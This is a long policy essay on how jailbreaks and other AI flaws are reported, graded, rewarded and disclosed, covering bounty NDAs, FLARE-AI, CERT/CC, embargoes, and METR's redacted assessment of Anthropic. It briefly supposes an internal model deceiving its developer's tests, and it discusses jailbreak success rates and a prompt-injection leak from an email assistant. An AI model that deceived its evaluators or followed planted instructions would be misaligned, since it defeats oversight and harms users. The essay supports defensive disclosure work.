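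Other parts of the story are only allegations. Sacks said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an unnamed official who also said hours of talks had failed. But a source at Anthropic told Axios the government gave the company 90 minutes to remove the models and no details of the threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

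Tom's Hardware also cites a Semafor report, based on an unnamed source, that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the government had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. If the report is right, even an agreed severity scale might not have prevented the withdrawal.

The jailbreak would probably be rated CJS-0 based on Anthropic's evidence that it gave attackers nothing new. It would be rated high or critical based on Sacks's description. The framework would not have ended this disagreement, but it would have narrowed it to whether other available models could do the same work, which a neutral laboratory could test. Neutrality matters because Anthropic led the drafting after the dispute, and the draft's first criterion supports Anthropic's side.

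The fix shows why a percentage alone is hard to interpret. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts still produced useful help, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through are too vague to help an attacker, which, if true, matters more than the block rate. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Moussouris had warned that any fix would weaken the model for defenders.

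### Should developers grade their own products?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, complain that developers grade reports about their own models, often by rules that outsiders cannot read. They say OpenAI and Anthropic do this in their bounty programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which also bind researchers to secrecy. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside attacks, so they have a reason to grade successful attacks too low.

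The complaint about secrecy is well supported for those programmes, but less so for hacking now that Anthropic has published CJS. There is less evidence that the grades are unfair. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, reports from experience that these developers dispute the severity of findings. They could be protecting themselves, or testers could sometimes be overrating their own findings. Nobody has published a comparison of developers' grades with independent grades for the same reports.

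No developer seems to have publicly defended keeping its grading rules secret, so outsiders can only guess why they do it. The best reason is safety, since a very detailed rubric for biological weapons could show an attacker which missing steps matter most. Researchers might also tailor their submissions to the rubric and collect rewards for answers that would not help anyone cause harm. A less flattering possible reason is that developers fear lawsuits.

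The safety argument justifies hiding the answer key, but not the general criteria. CJS explains what makes a hacking jailbreak severe without explaining how to perform one. The levels and factors of a biological rubric could likewise be published while the specific dangerous steps stay confidential.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent expert hear appeals against the grade a developer gives a finding. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to report those cases in published statistics. This is a sensible check, provided the developer starts work on a fix before the appeal ends. The expert would need security clearance for the worst material and pay that doesn't depend on pleasing the developer.

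Appeals alone would not show how fair the grades are overall, because researchers will mostly appeal grades they think are too low. If an expert raised 30 grades out of 40 appeals, readers could not tell whether the other 400 reports were graded fairly. They could estimate this if the expert also regraded a random sample of reports, which would reveal grades that were too high as well.

### What a finding must include

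Nobody can check a grade without being able to repeat the attack. In its general security bounty programme, Anthropic refuses rewards for reports that lack enough detail to reproduce the problem. For an AI system, the private report to the developer should contain:

- the exact model version, date, settings, harness and safeguards
- every input in order, including planted files and earlier conversation
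- the number of attempts, with the failures as well as the successes
- the complete outputs, the definition of success and who or what applied it
- the time, money and expertise the attack took
- what other models or ordinary tools produced for the same task.

OpenAI also wants testers to explain how they checked for misleading results, such as a model exploiting the scoring.

Testers can easily leave out failed attempts, but a developer needs to know how many there were to work out how many times to repeat the test. If an attack succeeds 2% of the time, the developer needs about 150 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

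The success rate is also uncertain. Four successes in 200 tries is a rate of 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%, which puts the average cost per success between roughly $10 and $90. A report that gives only the $25 estimate makes the attack look better understood than it is. The email firm's testers should likewise give their supplier the harmless replies along with the leaks. Otherwise, the supplier's engineers might try the attack twenty times, see no leak and close the case.

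## How can an outsider report a flaw?

Even a complete, repeatable report is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Suppose an independent researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets detailed help with biological weapons from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI. She has no contract with any of them. She wants all four to fix the problem, and she hopes to be rewarded for her work and eventually publish something about it. Under the companies' published terms for 2026, she would probably have to give up at least one of those aims.

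### Where she can send it

Two of the four companies might pay her. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned its biological bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Researchers apply with their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). To win the April round (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026), a researcher had to find one prompt that got answers to all five of OpenAI's test questions, starting from a new conversation and without setting off moderation. OpenAI could choose to give a smaller award for a partial success.

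Anthropic's equivalent pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. It also requires an application and an NDA. In return, participants get free access to Anthropic's latest model with the current filters on, and permission to attack it. Anthropic may use their submissions indefinitely.

Anthropic also has two less formal routes, neither with a promised reward. *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, a help page that was online in January 2026, offers a form that anyone can use to report a universal biological jailbreak. The company's main security bounty excludes jailbreaks, but its May 2026 terms give an email address for reporting them.

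She would be better off if the jailbreak unlocked hacking help instead. When Anthropic published its draft severity scale in July, it also opened a channel for reporting jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that unlock such help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, but anyone can submit one without signing an NDA. Researchers can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they can report the same jailbreak to other companies.

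| Channel | Jailbreaks accepted | Top reward | NDA | Telling other affected companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal, biological | $50,000 | Yes | Not clearly allowed |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal, biological | $35,000 | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic public form | Universal, biological | None stated | None stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic cyber-jailbreak programme | Hacking, Fable 5 only | None | No | Allowed |

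OpenAI also launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March (OpenAI, 2026). It excludes jailbreaks but accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's agent, if the attack works at least half the time. The email firm's leak would fail that test even if the assistant were an OpenAI product, although a mass mailing would almost certainly trigger the leak. A threshold based on the attacker's cost would reject fewer serious attacks.

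The largest rewards are for flaws other than jailbreaks. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that in November OpenAI began offering up to that amount for exceptional critical findings. OpenAI's 2024 terms on Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts the bounty, excluded jailbreaks because they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

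Google and SpaceXAI are harder to reach. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that Google, SpaceXAI and Meta explicitly exclude jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they have. Google relies on buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that a user can mark a response as unsafe or report it as illegal, but can't describe the technique that produced it. Google doesn't acknowledge reports of unsafe responses or promise to act on reports of illegal ones.

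SpaceXAI asks people to email reports about its models. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used that address to report a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon and received only an automated reply. This is one case from more than a year ago, and SpaceXAI may have acted without telling him. But a researcher who hears nothing cannot tell whether to wait, try again or warn somebody else.

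Microsoft welcomes reports about AI more openly. Piao and colleagues put it among nine companies that actively encourage them, and by August 2025 it had changed its terms on AI flaws more often than any other company they studied. Microsoft also publishes a severity table for such flaws. One category covers inputs that reliably produce a highly unexpected output, which would not obviously include a jailbreak that works once in fifty tries.

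### Who else may she tell?

Participants in Anthropic's biological bounty may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it. They need Anthropic's express consent to discuss any jailbreak outside the programme, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, responses, findings and communications. The published terms of the two programmes set no end date for these restrictions.

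Confidentiality agreements create a problem for someone whose jailbreak works on four companies' models. If she submits it to both bounties, her agreement with each company may forbid her to tell the other. She would also need permission to tell the other two companies, Google and SpaceXAI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call sharing between companies legally ambiguous, and they want NDAs to include an exception for telling governments.

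Her safest course is probably to ask both companies, before she signs anything, for written permission to warn the others. She could also warn all four first and apply for the bounties afterwards. However, Anthropic pays only for "novel" jailbreaks, and its published terms don't specify whether one she has already reported to a competitor still qualifies.

Anthropic is much more relaxed about ordinary software flaws. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) encourages researchers to report a flaw separately to every AI company it affects, and promises never to restrict reports about similar flaws in other companies' services. Researchers must still wait for Anthropic's written notice before revealing the flaw in Anthropic's systems. When its own staff find flaws in other people's software, Anthropic aims to publish the details after 30 or 45 days, depending on severity, or after a patch.

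### Do jailbreaks need more secrecy?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's essay is the most detailed recent criticism of this system. They object to how developers grade reports and complain that most companies have no proper channel for jailbreaks, that the bounties silence researchers indefinitely, and that nobody has to pass a jailbreak on to the other companies it affects.

The essay slightly overstates the lack of reporting channels. It says a researcher outside the bounty programs has nowhere safe to send a chemical or biological jailbreak, but Anthropic has offered a form and an email address. Those routes may work badly, and the essay says that getting attention for a finding required contacting employees personally. Its complaint is well supported for Google and SpaceXAI.

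One good argument developers have for treating jailbreaks differently from software bugs is that publishing a dangerous jailbreak helps attackers more and defenders less. When somebody publishes a software flaw, thousands of system administrators learn what to patch. When somebody publishes a working biological jailbreak, anybody can copy it, but only a few developers can do anything about it.

The other argument is that many jailbreaks have no quick fix. Google has said that solving such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and its policy, as quoted by Piao and colleagues, states that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both sides may be right, because a developer that can block a known technique may still be unable to stop new ones. Anthropic,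 for example, blocked the technique reported in Fable 5 within weeks.

These arguments don't justify all of the current terms. The prompts and harmful answers are dangerous, which is a reason to hide them but hardly a reason to hide that a jailbreak existed or how long the fix took. The lack of a quick fix supports a longer embargo, but Anthropic's NDA also covers jailbreaks that the company has fixed. The lack of a quick fix also doesn't explain why a company would refuse to accept reports, since a developer that cannot yet block a technique can at least look for accounts that are using it.

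Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a narrower NDA. Researchers would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Both men would benefit from this, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave's organisation both look for jailbreaks. Their proposal still seems a better balance than permanent silence, because it protects the material that could hurt people.

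Strict secrecy may also drive researchers away. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty, many users of the forum Hacker News objected to the NDA, and one who worked in the field called it "a lot to ask". Forum commenters are not a representative sample, and nobody knows how many skilled researchers declined to apply. Anthropic has acknowledged that without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

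The essay also suggests that companies may ignore reports because they fear lawsuits. As evidence that companies worry about liability, it cites OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in favor of a bill to limit liability for mass harm. OpenAI later withdrew its support for the bill. The testimony makes the worry plausible, but does not show that any company left a report unanswered because of it.

### What legal risk does she run?

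Asking a model for forbidden help usually breaks the developer's usage policy, whatever the reason for asking. The most likely penalty is losing the researcher's account, which would stop her work on that model. The developer could also sue. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, point out that terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and that a broad reading of either could deter researchers. For example, a researcher who uses a short script to send the same request 200 times is arguably collecting data automatically.

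Computer-misuse law adds to the uncertainty. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, and a company could argue that breaking its terms removes that authorisation. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. This policy helps people who look for security flaws, but it does not bind private companies, and it is less clear that studying biased or harmful answers counts as security research. Copyright law can also restrict bypassing technical locks, and in 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research into AI systems' harmful outputs.

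In 2024, Longpre and other researchers called on AI companies to offer testers a safe harbour against both lawsuits and account suspensions. Protection from suspension matters because a promise not to sue is of little use to a tester who has lost access to the model.

Some companies have since offered legal protection, but it often doesn't clearly cover jailbreaks. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its disclosure policy. Anthropic alone decides what counts as good faith, and the policy's list of exclusions includes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". The same policy invites people to email jailbreaks to the company, but those who do can't be sure that the promise covers the testing behind their report.

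In January 2026, HackerOne published a broader model text, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that companies adopting it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action, and to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. They also agree to support researchers if somebody else brings a claim over authorised work. According to *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (Johnson, 2026), the text covers research into safety and unexpected behaviour as well as security.

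The text is voluntary and applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If the email firm adopted it, the firm could not sue a researcher who attacked the assistant in good faith. But the AI developer that supplies the model could still close the researcher's account.

Piao and colleagues, whose data ran to August 2025, found that only about 54 of the 264 companies they studied, or a fifth, had a safe harbour. Safe harbours were more common in the 48 policies that mentioned AI flaws (67%) than in the other 120 (18%). Those 48 policies were also more likely to commit to a response time (65% against 31%).

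*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) examined ten US state bills on the most capable models and found no safe harbour for security research done with an AI model's help. The bills regulate developers rather than researchers. One from Michigan, for example, would make large developers plan for cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". A cautious developer might block legitimate security work along with the attacks, and a researcher would have no legal right to an exception.

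### How computer security handles a shared flaw

In computer security, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has acted since 1988 as an intermediary between the people who find flaws and the companies that must fix them. A researcher who finds a flaw in widely used software can report it once, even if it affects several companies. If CERT/CC finds the report valid, it works out which companies are affected, tells them, and helps them coordinate their fixes under an embargo. It then publishes an advisory, so no single company can suppress the finding for good.

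Each confirmed flaw can also get a CVE number, which identifies it in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The number lets a software maker, a hospital's security team and a government agency know they are all talking about the same problem, even if each describes it differently. It doesn't measure how serious the flaw is.

Much of this would work for jailbreaks. A neutral coordinator could tell all four companies at once, so that none of them would learn about the jailbreak from an attacker or a competitor. The researcher could also ask the coordinator for help if a company stopped replying.

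CVE numbers are harder to apply to AI models. A software flaw usually affects particular versions of a product, and a patch removes it. A jailbreak may work 60% of the time on one model and 2% on another, then stop working or start again after an update. If someone rewords it to get past a new filter, people could reasonably disagree about whether it is the same flaw or a new one. A useful CVE entry would have to record which models were tested, when, and how often the jailbreak worked on each, and someone would have to repeat the tests.

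Testers and developers may not agree that a jailbreak should be disclosed like a security vulnerability. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* treats universal jailbreaks this way and gives developers advance warning of them. It reserves this treatment for serious flaws that have a feasible technical fix, and handles most other problems with a model's behaviour separately. Google's view that jailbreaks may be impossible to prevent fully would seem to exclude them from this treatment. AEF-1, the voluntary standard for outside evaluators, requires testers to publish a disclosure policy, but that policy cannot oblige a developer to treat a finding in the same way.

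### FLARE-AI

In March 2025, Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors proposed a version of this system for AI. They wanted a standard flaw report, legal wording that companies could adopt to protect researchers, bounties for more than security flaws, and a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass reports to everyone affected. A report would list the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the policy it broke and, for flaws in a model's output, how often the bad output appears. Longpre and Appel argue that a company email address is not enough, because researchers can't use it to follow a report anonymously through to a fix.

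Several of the same people then built FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), an open-source reporting system. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, first compared 12 existing systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three let reporters remain anonymous. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Most recorded only the model's name or left an open box for other details. Developers said they also need to know the version and whether the person used a website, a programming interface or another company's product.

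The researchers also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect them. Anyone who wants to warn a dozen organisations therefore has to fill in their forms one by one. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that this could take a day or more.

FLARE-AI replaces those forms with one. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Anyone who answers yes to the last question is directed to the proper authorities and cannot continue, because possessing such material can be illegal even as evidence. The other answers determine which later questions appear. Six fields are required, and a reporter can fill in up to 30.

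The system then produces a report that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the models named in the report. These can include developers, government agencies, incident databases and CERT/CC. The reporter chooses the recipients, or can download the report and send it privately. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally by default, which avoids creating a single collection of unfixed flaws for criminals to steal.

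Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 people from 32 organisations. The group included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but the published list has nobody from Microsoft or SpaceXAI. Reporters wanted a short form and recipients wanted more detail, so the compulsory core is small. The team accepts that it heard mainly from North American and European organisations.

There is still little evidence that FLARE-AI works. Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found before, and their complaints led to changes such as adding "unknown" as an answer. These tests showed that people could use the form, but not that it gets flaws fixed sooner. Longpre and colleagues leave its effects on reporting rates and coordination to future research.

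The paper presents automatic delivery of reports to many recipients as a main feature of FLARE-AI, but when the team released it publicly on 1 July 2026, Zhu and colleagues described it as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. For the others, it produced a list of suggested recipients and a file to download.

The link to CERT/CC may matter more than the form. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, CERT/CC's online system for managing cases. CERT/CC specialists review each report and, if it deserves further action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue CVE numbers and public notes.

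For the researcher with the biological jailbreak, one form could therefore start the process of warning all four companies. But she would get no bounty, and FLARE-AI could not release her from an NDA she had already signed. She should ask CERT/CC how it handles biological material before sending the full prompts and answers. Security engineers may not be able to judge whether a weapons recipe is accurate, and the report would be dangerous if it leaked.

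### Would a clearinghouse work?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to go further and create an independent clearinghouse. It would check who was submitting a report, have specialists assess the jailbreak, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the researcher publish and pay a reward from a fund the companies pay into. It would also publish figures on how many jailbreaks it received and how long each developer took to fix them.

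A clearinghouse that checked reports before passing them on would save a lot of work. Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, reports that large technology companies complain of a flood of badly researched bug reports written by AI. A system that makes it easy to contact everyone could make this worse. Suppose 1,000 weak reports each go to 12 organisations, and checking one takes half an hour. The organisations would spend 6,000 hours in total, while a clearinghouse that checked each report once would spend 500.

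The reward fund would also remove an incentive to keep flaws quiet. At present, a researcher can earn $50,000 by reporting a flaw to one company and agreeing not to disclose it, but nothing by warning several companies through an open channel. If the companies paid into a common fund, she could warn several of them and still be paid. The payment could rise with the number of models affected.

Joining would be voluntary unless a law required it, and companies that now ignore reports have the least reason to pay for more of them. According to Carnegie Mellon University, recent US federal initiatives have called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, and FLARE-AI and CERT/CC could form part of it. A clearinghouse limited to cybersecurity might not accept a report of a biological jailbreak.

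Competition law may be another obstacle, because a clearinghouse would help rival companies coordinate their responses. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, discuss a proposed bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks. Even without the bill, the Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among members that include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for figures on how much the members use the agreement. Those figures would help a researcher decide whether telling one member is enough or whether she must also contact the others herself.

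## What should be published, when, and who decides?

Reporting a flaw to the company that can fix it is rarely controversial. People disagree about who else should learn of it, in how much detail, and after how long. These decisions can be made separately. A tester can tell the public that a jailbreak exists without explaining how it works, or show a developer the whole method without telling its competitors anything.

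### Who needs to know what

A finding may be useful to the model's developer, other developers whose models could have the same flaw, governments, and the public. Each could receive up to four layers of information: that the flaw exists, how severe it is, how it works, and the harmful output, such as weapons instructions that a jailbroken model wrote.

| | Developer | Other affected developers | Governments | Public |
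|---|---|---|---|---|
| That the flaw exists | Little dispute | Little dispute in principle, though contracts may forbid it | Little dispute if the flaw could cause a disaster | Disputed: when |
| How severe it is | Little dispute | Little dispute in principle | Little dispute if the flaw could cause a disaster | Disputed: when, and on whose scale |
| How it works | Little dispute | Disputed: may expose trade secrets | Disputed: which agencies, and how securely | Disputed: when, and whether at all |
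| The harmful output | Little dispute, if sent securely | Seldom needed | Disputed: specialists may need it to judge the danger | Little dispute that dangerous output should stay secret |

The developer needs every layer because its engineers have to reproduce a flaw before they can fix it. But hardly anyone wants to give the public a working recipe for a weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want researchers to be able to publish much more than they can now, would still keep full prompts and dangerous answers secret. Some harmful output is safe to print, though. If a chatbot invents a court case, readers can judge the mistake much better when they see it.

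The hardest part of disclosure is deciding who should see the attack method. Other developers need to know how an attack works to test their own models properly, but the explanation may reveal how the filters work on the model that was attacked. A government may need the method to protect hospitals or power stations, but some governments also carry out cyber attacks and could be tempted to use an unfixed flaw.

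Sorting information this way is practical. METR sorts what it learns from developers into six confidentiality levels, from public to material that only a few of its staff may see. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

### Reasons to publish early

A publication date puts pressure on a developer to fix a reported flaw. Without one, repairs compete with new features for engineers' time, and a researcher whose report goes unanswered has nothing to bargain with.

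Early notice also lets users protect themselves before a fix exists. The email firm's testers could warn other businesses that planted messages can make an assistant leak data, without revealing the message they used. Those businesses could then start, that same day, to require an employee's approval for every outgoing email.

Publication also lets other people check the finding. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the industry cannot develop safety standards while it relies on judgments that outsiders cannot examine. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Published evidence, in this view, lets companies copy one another's safety methods in enough detail to learn whether they work. It brings in scientists who would suffer from a catastrophe but have much less to gain than company employees from faster development. It also helps readers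 tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

Cotra writes about the risk of losing control of AI, a subject with few settled methods. Cotra's argument is strong for measurements and for accounts of how a company monitors its models. It is weaker for a working jailbreak, because a second laboratory could confirm the success rate privately. Cotra also accepts some limits. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in included an appendix on methods, but METR did not share its prompts or code.

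### Reasons to wait

Publishing a method gives it to people who could not have found it themselves, and a partial fix may not make up for that. Suppose ten attackers know a jailbreak that works 20% of the time. If each tries it once, they can expect two successes. The developer then adds a filter that cuts the success rate to 2%, the finder publishes the method, and 1,000 people try it once each. They can expect 20 successes, ten times as many as before.

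Secrecy helps only until attackers find the flaw. If they have a 1% chance of finding it each day, they have about a 60% chance of finding it within 90 days (1 − 0.99^90). At 0.1% a day, the chance is about 9%. An embargo therefore protects much better against an obscure technique than an obvious one. Nobody knows the true daily chance, but the time testers needed to find the flaw is a rough guide.

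Models with public weights are a harder case. There is less reason to wait for a fix before publishing, because the fix will never reach the copies that people have already downloaded. Keeping the method secret may still protect people for a while, but the businesses that run the model need to know that it has a weakness so they can add filters or switch models.

A duty to publish could also discourage developers from looking for flaws. METR acknowledged this problem in a preliminary note on what companies should disclose, according to the news aggregator PulseAugur. METR's proposals include tiered disclosure, in which a company shares some information only with government bodies, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary.

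### Why 90 days suits some flaws and not others

Computer-security researchers usually give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. This deadline makes sense if the company can write a fix in that time, its customers can install it, and attackers gain little from the details afterwards.

Ordinary software faults in AI products usually meet these conditions. If a missing permission check lets one employee's assistant read another employee's inbox, the firm could add the check well within 90 days, and publishing the fault after that would endanger nobody.

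A jailbreak of a closed model meets these conditions only in part. The developer can update a filter for every user at once, and Anthropic blocked the technique reported in Claude Fable 5 within weeks. But a filter that catches one wording may miss another, so the details can remain useful to attackers after the fix. After the 90 days, the finder could reasonably publish the jailbreak's severity and how long the developer took to respond, but withhold the wording.

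Disclosure deadlines work poorly for prompt injection, because the deadline would nearly always pass before the flaw was fixed. Customers can still take precautions, so they need an early warning more than they need the details of the attack.

For some findings, delaying publication barely reduces the danger. Instructions for making a biological weapon are just as dangerous after a 90-day embargo. But a finding that a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a common medicine may not need an embargo, because attackers gain nothing from it and users remain at risk until they hear about it.

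It would be better to set a separate date for disclosing each layer of a finding. The public might learn within 30 days that a serious flaw exists, and within 90 days how severe it is. The method could stay unpublished until the flaw is fixed or an independent person decides that secrecy no longer helps. Having a default matters more than the exact numbers, because anyone who wanted more time would have to explain why.

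### What embedded testers may publish

Embedded testers publish under the terms of a contract, which also covers findings that are not attacks, such as how well a company monitors its own models. METR's terms at Anthropic and Transluce's at OpenAI are the clearest examples.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | None | Transluce has editorial control, but may not publish results about internal-only models |
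| Redactions | Anthropic may remove any non-public information | OpenAI may request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Delay | METR published a week after its work at Anthropic ended | OpenAI receives the report before release |
| Disputes | Anthropic can decide on redactions alone | Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee |
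| Describing the limits | METR may disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether its findings depended on them | Transluce may disclose that restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could matter more than any redaction. If Transluce found that such a model deceived OpenAI's tests, the public would not hear about it from Transluce, even though employees might already be using the model every day. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, so somebody outside OpenAI's management will at least see them, but the committee is part of OpenAI's own foundation and is not a substitute for an outside reader.

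OpenAI published general protocols for all four of its assessors, with sections on resolving disputes and on disclosure periods. It also agreed that Apollo Research could explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency" and considers the agreement an essential part of the pilot. The right proved useful in less than three weeks, when the two sides had a dispute over access.

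The terms for METR's *Frontier Risk Report* gave the four participating companies some control over what was published. They approved which non-public facts could appear, received a draft a week before publication, and could withdraw without any public announcement. An unannounced withdrawal is more worrying than a redaction, because readers can't tell that anything is missing. If the company with the worst results had withdrawn, the remaining results would have looked like a fair picture of the industry.

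### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

A developer can restrict much of the evidence behind an assessment without changing its conclusion, as happened with METR's largest published assessment of Anthropic. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research and development. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR could publish that conclusion freely, but it wrote on 5 November that "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

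Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that could help its competitors move faster. This reason is serious, because a detailed account of how one company doubled its pace might help others do the same, which would worsen the risk that METR was studying. But the same reason would justify removing almost anything of commercial value, and Anthropic alone decided what to remove. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published three weeks earlier, had listed computing and training information as examples of what the company could not share for commercial reasons. An assessment of research speed depends heavily on that information. Each redaction may well have been narrow, as Anthropic had promised, but together they removed most of the best evidence.

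METR responded with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the items it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said that the table and the notes in its text covered every redaction important to its conclusions. Some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what they concealed.

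The table shows what evidence is missing, but not which conclusion that evidence supports. METR's main public measure was a benchmark index on which Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. A sceptic could conclude from these figures that the change was modest. The table shows that METR also had estimates of progress in algorithms, but a reader cannot tell whether they would support 1.4 or 3.

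Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. METR was more cautious and said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. That makes the redactions a bigger problem, because a second opinion is most useful when evidence is ambiguous. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

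Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report, and suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. If Congress kept that version secret, it could check the evidence without revealing it to competitors.

A table of redactions also cannot list evidence that nobody collected. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so there was nothing to redact. METR disclosed the change anyway, and other testers should do the same whenever a developer narrows the scope.

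### Can readers trust what they cannot check?

The more evidence a developer withholds, the more readers depend on the tester's independence. In September, before METR's assessment came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR had too few staff, had no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away, and was too close to the company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some of them. In the November report, it also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one member of the team, who declined it. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

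METR's record is better than this criticism suggests. In May 2026, METR concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the report's use of a staff survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Gyges is still right about authority, since METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

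Earlier assessments lost much less to redaction. Sato, a METR employee, listed what METR had redacted from its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5: details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. None of this affected METR's conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it, but Anthropic redacted nothing.

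Anthropic removed nothing from the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which it could have vetoed, but removed a great deal from the November team's review, which it had no power to veto. The most likely explanation is that the November team had deeper access. It studied some of the company's most valuable research data, while Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on an internal risk report. A few cases cannot prove a pattern, but deeper access will probably lead to more redactions even when a developer acts in good faith.

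Testers can help by judging the redactions as well as listing them. In March 2026, METR reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR received a confidential supplement and five passages missing from the public version, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold this evidence. Readers can't make that assessment themselves, so testers' reports should normally include it.

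### What system cards reveal about outside testing

Most information about AI risks has come from the companies themselves, as Chan and Huamani (2026) pointed out in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Much of it appears in system cards, which developers publish with new models to describe their tests and safeguards.

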